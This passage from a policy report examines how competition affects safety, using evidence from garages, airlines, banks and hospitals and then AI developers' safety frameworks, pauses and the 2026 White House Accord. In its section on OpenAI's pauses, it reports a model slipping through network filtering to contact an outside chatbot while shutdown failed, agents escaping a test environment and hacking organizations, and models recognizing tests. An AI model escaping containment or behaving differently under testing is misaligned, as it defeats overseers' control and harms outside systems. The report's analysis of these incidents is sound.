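| Garages that test only their own organization's vehicles | −0.82 |

The overall effect is small. An additional rival leads a garage to pass a little over 1 percent of the cars it would otherwise fail, although the first rival has about three times that effect. Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition led garages to pass at least 39,000 extra cars. The differences between groups are more convincing than the average effect, because competition made garages more lenient where cheating was easy and where customers were likely to leave. Owners of luxury cars switch garages less, and competition had no clear effect on their cars'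 test results.

In this study, Bennett and colleagues estimated the effect of the number of rivals. They also found some evidence on geographic closeness, since an extra rival mattered less when they counted rivals within a wider radius of each garage. They had no data on the garages' finances.

The paper concludes that new garages lead the race to the bottom. New garages do respond more strongly to competition, and they are at greater risk of closing, since 40 percent close within a year, but they are not usually the most lenient. With no rivals, a new garage passes about one percentage point fewer cars than an established one. The paper estimates that a new garage becomes more lenient than an established one only when it has at least five rivals nearby, and the average garage has 1.6.

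Garages don't choose their locations at random, and Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove causation. The last row of the table covers garages that test only police cars or university vans. These garages have no customers to lose, so neighboring garages should make no difference, yet they passed fewer vehicles when they had more neighbors. This suggests that crowded areas differ in ways the study didn't capture.

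Carmakers have cheated on emissions too. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that used emissions measured on the road, because Volkswagen's cars could detect a laboratory test and change how they ran. The researchers measured competition by a company's market share and by the number of similar models a buyer could choose instead. They found more cheating where competition was fierce. Of all this evidence, the number of similar models comes closest to measuring how well matched rivals are.

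### Airlines with falling profits

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Nancy Rose (1990) studied whether less profitable firms have worse safety records, using data on 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, so that the cost of an accident would not distort the result. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents, or about 3.2 per million departures instead of 3.4.

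The link between airlines' finances and their safety became stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time, so it can't be explained by lasting differences in management, which might make some airlines both lose money and crash more. The table uses these comparisons to show what happened when an airline's margin fell by five percentage points. Incidents are dangerous events that don't cause serious injury or damage.

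| Airline's size | Change in accidents | Change in reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Small | +15% | +23% |
| Medium | +9% | +15% |
| Large | +3% (not statistically significant) | −4% |

Small and large airlines that broke even had about the same accident rate, after allowing for their routes and experience. The accident rates of small airlines were more sensitive to financial losses. Rose suggests that large airlines may have had easier access to finance, or that federal inspectors may have watched them more closely. Either explanation implies that a small AI developer would be a particular concern only when its finances worsen.

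The main weakness is that accidents are rare, so the accident figures alone can't rule out that profits affect airlines of all sizes equally. Incidents are far more common, and the effect of profits on them clearly differs by airline size, but airlines report incidents themselves, and a careful airline may report more of them. In a separate analysis of 105 airlines, Evans estimated nearly the same average effect of profits on accidents, though less precisely.

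Later work conflicts with the simple rule that poorer airlines are more dangerous. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, Peter Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 percent by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal, its likelihood of an accident fell by 7 percent. One possible explanation is that an airline just short of its target can reach it by postponing some maintenance, while an airline far below it can't. Close rivals may cut safety for a similar reason, because a small saving can decide who wins.

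The number of competing airlines had no visible effect on accident risk. The United States stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, and new airlines entered the market. Rose found no rise in accident risk afterwards, in data that could have revealed one. But technology was improving throughout the period and may have hidden any harm from the extra competition.

### Banks with less to lose

Banking research links the number of rivals to financial weakness. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), Michael Keeley argued that a bank protected from competition is careful because it would lose a valuable licence if it failed. When new competitors reduce its future profits, the licence is worth less and the bank has less reason to be careful. Deposit insurance makes this worse, because insured depositors don't mind if their bank takes risks.

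Suppose a bank's owners have $300 million invested, and the bank can take a gamble with a 90 percent chance of earning $100 million and a 10 percent chance of ruining the bank. If the bank's future profits are worth $1 billion, the expected gain is $90 million and the expected loss is $130 million, so the bank refuses. If competition reduces those future profits to $400 million, the expected loss falls to $70 million and the bank accepts.

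Keeley tested this on large American bank holding companies in the 1970s and 1980s, using the ratio of a bank's market value to its book value as a sign of market power. Banks with a higher ratio held more capital for each dollar of assets. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors considered them safer. Here the number of rivals affects a bank's risk-taking by changing how much the bank has to lose. The weakness is that a well-run bank would have a high market value and a low risk of failure even if competition affected neither. Keeley's results also don't cover small banks.

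Later evidence is mixed. Jith Jayaratne and Philip Strahan (1998) studied American states that began to let banks open branches statewide. Loan losses fell by roughly 0.3 percentage points at first and 0.5 in the long run, largely because better banks took business from worse ones. But branching also spread banks' risks across more places, so competition may not explain the whole decline. John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló (2005) added a theoretical reason to expect competition to help. It lowers interest rates on loans, which gives borrowers less reason to take risks themselves.

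Researchers disagree partly because they measure competition differently, which can lead them to different conclusions about the same market. Gabriel Jiménez, Jose Lopez and Jesús Saurina (2013) found a curved relationship between risk and market concentration among Spanish banks. When they measured banks' profit margins on loans instead, higher margins went with fewer bad loans, as Keeley would predict.

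The cleanest test comes from a late nineteenth-century law in the United States, which required founders of a national bank to have $50,000 of capital in a town of up to 6,000 people and $100,000 in a somewhat larger one. Mark Carlson, Sergio Correia and Stephan Luck (2022) compared towns just above and below the 6,000 cutoff. In the smaller towns, where starting a bank took less capital, banks lent more, took more risk and failed more often. Town size near the cutoff has little to do with how well anyone runs a bank, so this is strong evidence that easier entry caused the additional risk. The federal government did not yet insure deposits, so deposit insurance can't be the whole explanation.

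Thanassoulis (2022) shows theoretically that a market can resist misconduct even when it has many small firms, if firms respond to newcomers by specializing in a niche. Specialized firms have less need to copy what a reckless rival does.

### When competition makes firms safer

Competition between English hospitals had opposite effects in two periods. In the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts from buyers who negotiated prices and could see waiting times but not death rates. Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage (2008) found that hospitals facing more competition reduced waiting times, but that more of their heart attack patients died. A 2006 reform let patients choose their hospital, at prices fixed by the government and with more published information about quality. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) found that death rates then fell more where hospitals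 faced more competition.

Hospitals seem to have improved what was visible to the people choosing between them. Fixed prices also mattered, since a hospital couldn't win patients by charging less. But fixed prices alone don't make competition safe. New York's garages had them too, and the owner of a polluting car wants a lenient emissions test, whereas a hospital patient wants good care.

Airline passengers want safety but can rarely judge it. Savage observes that airlines seldom compete openly on safety, even though it may be the most important part of their service. Much of the pressure to be safe comes from better-informed parties. Rose points out that a safer airline may pay lower insurance premiums and wages, and federal inspectors can penalize an unsafe one. An airline also loses its own aircraft and crew in a crash, which makes neglecting safety expensive even if passengers never learn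 what caused the crash.

Less rivalry can also make a product more harmful, because cooperation between rivals protects the public only if they agree to be more careful. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen instead agreed to limit the size of the tanks that hold a fluid for cleaning diesel exhaust, because bigger tanks would have taken up trunk space. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding over this technology.

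### What carries over to AI developers

How far these results apply to AI depends first on what customers can see. A business that uses an AI model soon notices wrong answers and lost files, and can switch suppliers. The business is much less likely to notice whether the model would help a stranger build a weapon. Competition could therefore make AI more reliable while reducing the safety work that customers don't see, much as competing hospitals in the 1990s shortened waiting times while more of their heart attack patients died.

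Relying on repeat customers makes a developer care more about what those customers want, which isn't always safety. Repeat business gives airlines a reason to avoid crashes, but it also gives garages that test emissions a reason to pass cars that should fail. AI customers want a model that doesn't delete their data, but some also want one that refuses fewer requests. If fulfilling those requests harms outsiders, as car exhaust does, the need to keep customers can work against safety.

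Liability can make a developer pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what it owns. As with Keeley's banks, a company with more to lose has more reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it. Rose's findings suggest that a young AI company that is losing money would be less safe, as small airlines were. But the same company should be careful if investors value its future profits at hundreds of billions of dollars. A fall in that valuation could be more dangerous than the losses, because the company would then be short of money and have less to protect.

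Regulation can weaken the effect of competition, depending on how it is designed. New York inspected every testing garage in 2010, openly or undercover, and garages still passed too many older cars. Competition made no difference for newer cars, which faced a stricter technical rule that left less room for cheating. This suggests that AI safety tests need to be hard to manipulate, and that punishing the occasional offender may not be enough.

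The garages are more like companies that audit AI than companies that build it. If a law requires an audit but lets each developer choose and pay its auditor, auditors could compete by being lenient. A regulator could reduce this temptation by assigning auditors, or by paying them from a common fund so that they don't lose a customer when they fail a developer.

The protein races most resemble AI research, because teams work in secret and being first brings a large share of the reward. But a biologist can repeat a careless experiment, whereas a developer that releases a dangerous model can't undo a disaster or recall copies that others have downloaded, even if it can withdraw the model from its own service.

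## What AI developers and governments have done

Since 2025, AI developers have published safety rules that refer to their rivals, OpenAI has twice paused training, and governments have cited each other's progress to justify their own policies. Most of this evidence is about who is ahead technically or whether rivals exist at all. Only the comparison of safety ratings with revenue directly concerns economic size.

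Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These documents explain how a company will manage the risks of more capable models. Most such measures are voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of them by law.

### Rules that depend on rivals

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with a "Critical" level also needs them during development. But OpenAI can lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It must first confirm that the rival has done so, announce the change publicly and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

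Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar clause. Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because its own addition to the risk would then be small. In a looser clause from February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols."

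The reasoning behind these clauses works better for deliberate misuse than for a system escaping its developer's control. If a terrorist can already get help from an equally capable model without safeguards, OpenAI's safeguards achieve little. But if each of two systems has an independent 10 percent chance of escaping control and causing a disaster, releasing the second raises the total risk from 10 to 19 percent. Its developer adds 9 percentage points of risk, almost as much as if it had no rival.

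Such clauses could start the downward spiral in Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which each team sets its safety level slightly below the other's. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rivals would prevent this if every developer made it. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 80 out of 100 and a rival's rate 40. OpenAI could drop to 41, but the rival couldn't use the same clause to go lower, because it is already less protective than OpenAI. A developer that has made no such promise can still lead the others to lower their safeguards, as the most reckless player does in Polborn's model. All three clauses depend only on how careful a rival is, not on its wealth or on who is ahead.

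OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, alongside its older Preparedness Framework, to cover the models subject to California's and the European Union's AI laws. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. This makes the developer's promises more credible, but it also gives the developer a reason to promise less or keep an escape clause. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

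### Anthropic's change of policy

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train more dangerous models unless it had adequate safeguards for them. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. In its new policy, Anthropic warns that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

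This is the clearest case of a leading developer naming its rivals as the reason for a weaker commitment. It doesn't prove that Anthropic cut corners, because a company can promise less and still do the same safety work. Anthropic also promised regular risk reports and said it would match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

According to TIME, Anthropic still committed to delaying development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its caution therefore depends on its position in the race, as the leader's does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If three companies made the same commitment and each thought it was level with the others, none would have to delay, however high the risk. A leader that didn't realize it was ahead wouldn't have to delay either.

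By September, Karpf was describing Anthropic as the leader, so the first condition may already have been met. The second condition depends on Anthropic's own judgment. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause, according to Axios.

### Safety ratings and company size

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes an index in which outside experts grade developers' safety practices. The table shows the December 2025 scores, where 4 is an A and 1 is a D. Revenue is for the whole company, in billions of dollars, and training compute is for its largest model with a public figure or estimate.

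| Developer | Safety score | Revenue | Training compute (operations) | Models in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | about 9 a year | Undisclosed | Leading group |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | about 20 a year | Undisclosed | Leading group |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 403 | Undisclosed | Leading group |
| xAI | 1.17 | about 0.5 a year | 5 × 10²⁶ | Leading group |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 1.12 | under 0.2 | 4 × 10²⁴ | Months behind |
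| Meta | 1.10 | 201 | 4 × 10²⁵ | Months behind |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | Undisclosed | 3 × 10²⁴ | Months behind |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | about 137 | 5 × 10²⁴ | Months behind |

The xAI compute figure is Epoch AI's estimate. The Chinese figures are calculated from the model sizes and amounts of training data that the developers published.

Among the seven companies with known revenue, there is little correlation between revenue and safety score (rank correlation −0.14). Anthropic has the highest score with about 2 percent of Alphabet's revenue, while Meta and Alibaba have high revenue and low scores. Revenue understates the size of the younger companies, which also spend investors' money, but compute, another measure of size, shows little link to the scores either. Z.ai and DeepSeek used less than a hundredth of xAI's compute and scored almost as well.

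Position in the race predicts the scores better. The four developers in the leading group have the four highest scores, which would happen by chance only once in 70 times. The evidence is weaker than those odds suggest, because xAI, in fourth place, is only 0.05 points ahead of Z.ai, and the large gap is between the top three and everyone else. Three of the four developers that were behind are also Chinese, and the index gives credit for publishing safety policies and test results, which American developers have done more often. The fourth developer that was behind, Meta, is a rich American company and scored slightly below Z.ai.

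Even an accurate safety index of about ten companies could show very little about the relationship between size and safety. If the true correlation were 0.5, a sample of ten would detect it only about 30 percent of the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would require about 29 companies, more than there are at or near the frontier. A score also measures how much safety work a company does, not how much pressure from rivals has reduced that work. Anthropic could therefore score highest and still be cutting corners, and DeepSeek could score poorly without doing so.

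Comparing each company with itself over time avoids some of these problems, because its nationality and founders stay the same. Between July and December 2025, Zhipu's score rose from 0.62 to 1.12 and DeepSeek's from 0.37 to 1.02, while xAI's fell from 1.23 to 1.17. The two Chinese companies were still behind in December, so catching up can't explain their improvement. Their scores may have risen simply because the graders had more documents to read.

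The timing of safety reports for individual models doesn't follow company size either. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one the following month. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 without a detailed safety evaluation, then included one in its paper on the model, which *Nature* published in September.

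Close rivals have sometimes become more careful at the same time. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did this in May and OpenAI in July, when their models were close in capability. Neither lost much speed, since both still released their models. This is therefore a weak test of the theory that parity is dangerous, which predicts less safety only where safety measures slow developers down.

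Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often recognize when someone is testing them, so a developer that tests for as long as before may learn less. Comparing test durations between years or companies can therefore make a developer look more careful than it is.

### Why OpenAI paused

OpenAI's decisions in the summer and fall of 2026 are the best-documented case of a leading developer slowing down.

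| Date | What OpenAI did | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and kept its largest planned run on hold | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that its Astra model could be critically dangerous in cybersecurity |
| September 20 to October 1 | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model got around restrictions on internet access |
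| September 28 | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorized behavior |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pause to the first two developments in the table and to rapid progress in the company's research. It mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but doesn't give a lead over rivals or a rival's behavior as a reason. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already required safeguards during development for a model with critical capabilities.

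OpenAI's September pause came after a model working on a research question used a gap in network filtering to contact an outside chatbot, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model and planned a new run instead.

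A lead doesn't explain the timing of either pause well. If OpenAI had paused because it was far enough ahead, the decision would probably have followed a widening gap, not a security failure. Together, the two pauses lasted only about 25 days, about a fifth of the roughly four months that separated the ten best models in late 2025. OpenAI may have needed to be near the front to pause for that long, but it didn't need a large lead. It is harder to judge how much keeping the largest run on hold set OpenAI back, because that delay continued after the first pause.

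Incidents explain the timing much better, though they don't always lead to a pause. Anthropic admitted that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organizations, but in August it was arguing that it didn't need to stop. The two companies' incidents may have differed in severity, or OpenAI's safeguards may have been weaker. OpenAI's pause would be a sign of earlier neglect only if its safeguards were weaker.

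*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, public incidents slowed OpenAI down after private warnings had not. It is unclear whether the executives dismissed the warnings because of competition or because they thought them exaggerated.

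The effects of outside pressure are hard to separate from those of the incidents that caused it. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman discussed a coordinated pause with staff after resignations and public warnings from former researchers. The Senate was also investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives met President Trump. The timing suited the company, but it also had a technical reason for the delay. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) explains that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorized actions.

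A shortage of chips may have mattered too. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because Astra was using so much computing power, according to Siddiqui. Pausing training could free chips for customers, but nobody has shown that this influenced the decision. Safety work also needs chips. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. That percentage may be similar for a small company, but the engineering needed to isolate training from the internet is closer to a fixed cost, which a large company can more easily afford.

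The pauses produced safety work. The August procedures gave staff 30 minutes to show that an alert was false before they had to stop the activity. By November OpenAI had a central system that could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI had also cut off frontier training from the live internet and introduced reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before public release. But the monitoring relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning, which isn't always an accurate account of what the model is trying to do, according to research cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

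OpenAI had launched Astra by September 11, less than four weeks after announcing the first pause. An incident can therefore make a developer stop to repair its safeguards without forcing it out of the race.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman propose shared safety standards while praising competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes them as arguing that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, and that OpenAI's own pause weakened its competitive position. This argument is consistent with the race models, but a company that has just paused also benefits if others have to do the same. Acting together also carries a legal risk. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's proposed slowdown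 helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit.

### An agreement to audit safety

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The one-page agreement is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

Each company agrees to four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

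1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the work.

Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies already followed several of these practices. The Accord could still matter for the companies that have done least. Among the American developers in the index, Meta and xAI scored about half as high as Anthropic or OpenAI. In Polborn's model, raising the standards of the least careful developer lowers the risk for everyone, even if the most careful ones change nothing.

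But, as Gan points out, the Accord has no penalties and doesn't limit speed. It also does little to reassure rivals, which is the purpose of outside evaluators in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The reports go to a company's own board, and competitors see them only if the company publishes them. Each company also finds its own auditor, much as New York's drivers choose who tests their cars.

The signatories disagree about how much more they need to do. Basu reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. The Accord leaves room for future laws, and the companies plan to meet regularly to develop standards. So far, a series of alarming incidents has led the US government to endorse audits but not a slower pace.

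The Accord also can't be used to test the effect of economic size, because all its signatories are worth many billions of dollars, they agreed to the same terms, and Chinese developers are not part of it.

### How Washington and Beijing invoke each other

The American government has repeatedly used competition with China to justify fewer restrictions. It presented its AI Action Plan of July 2025 as a "roadmap to win the race". Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the plan, on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws. In the order, he described the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and argued that American companies could win only if free of cumbersome regulation.

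These decisions are documented, but the rivalry may not have caused them. Sacks cited R1 to defend the cancellation of President Biden's executive order on AI, but the Republican Party had promised to repeal that order in July 2024, six months before R1 appeared. Its platform opposed the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The administration may have wanted less regulation anyway and used competition with China as a persuasive argument for it.

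The general outlook has also shifted away from safety. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) recalled that Vice President Vance had tried a year earlier to move the international discussion "from safety to opportunity". Other decisions fit poorly with an all-out race. Allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China earns money for an American company and the US government, but also helps China catch up.

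Chinese officials mostly refer to the United States as an obstacle. After the United States restricted chip exports, Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China had to become self-reliant in AI. That August, the Chinese government set a target of 70 percent adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and 90 percent by 2030. These targets are for using AI throughout the economy, and a country can gain a great deal from that without having the best model.

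China also has more binding rules than the United States at the national level. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. Much of this assessment concerns political and other forbidden content, so a model that passes may still be open to misuse or loss of control. But the requirement shows that a state can delay releases even when it is behind, if it considers the reason important enough.

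Chinese leaders publicly warn against uncontrolled competition. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that nobody can drive fast with confidence unless the brakes work. In July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organization and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Such proposals may reflect real concern, but international rules could also help a country that is behind by slowing the leader or giving others access to its technology.

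The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. A Brookings briefing from that month, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), describes the two governments as moving further apart. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Tech insiders are building bunkers* urged Trump to seek a treaty when Xi visited Washington in September, noting that Xi had expressed interest in a joint effort on AI governance. OpenAI also wants international standards, including on when development should slow or stop.

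US policy doesn't follow the pattern in Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader takes more care when its lead is wide than when it is narrow. American officials called for speed when R1 made the race look close, and they continued to do so while the best Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months.
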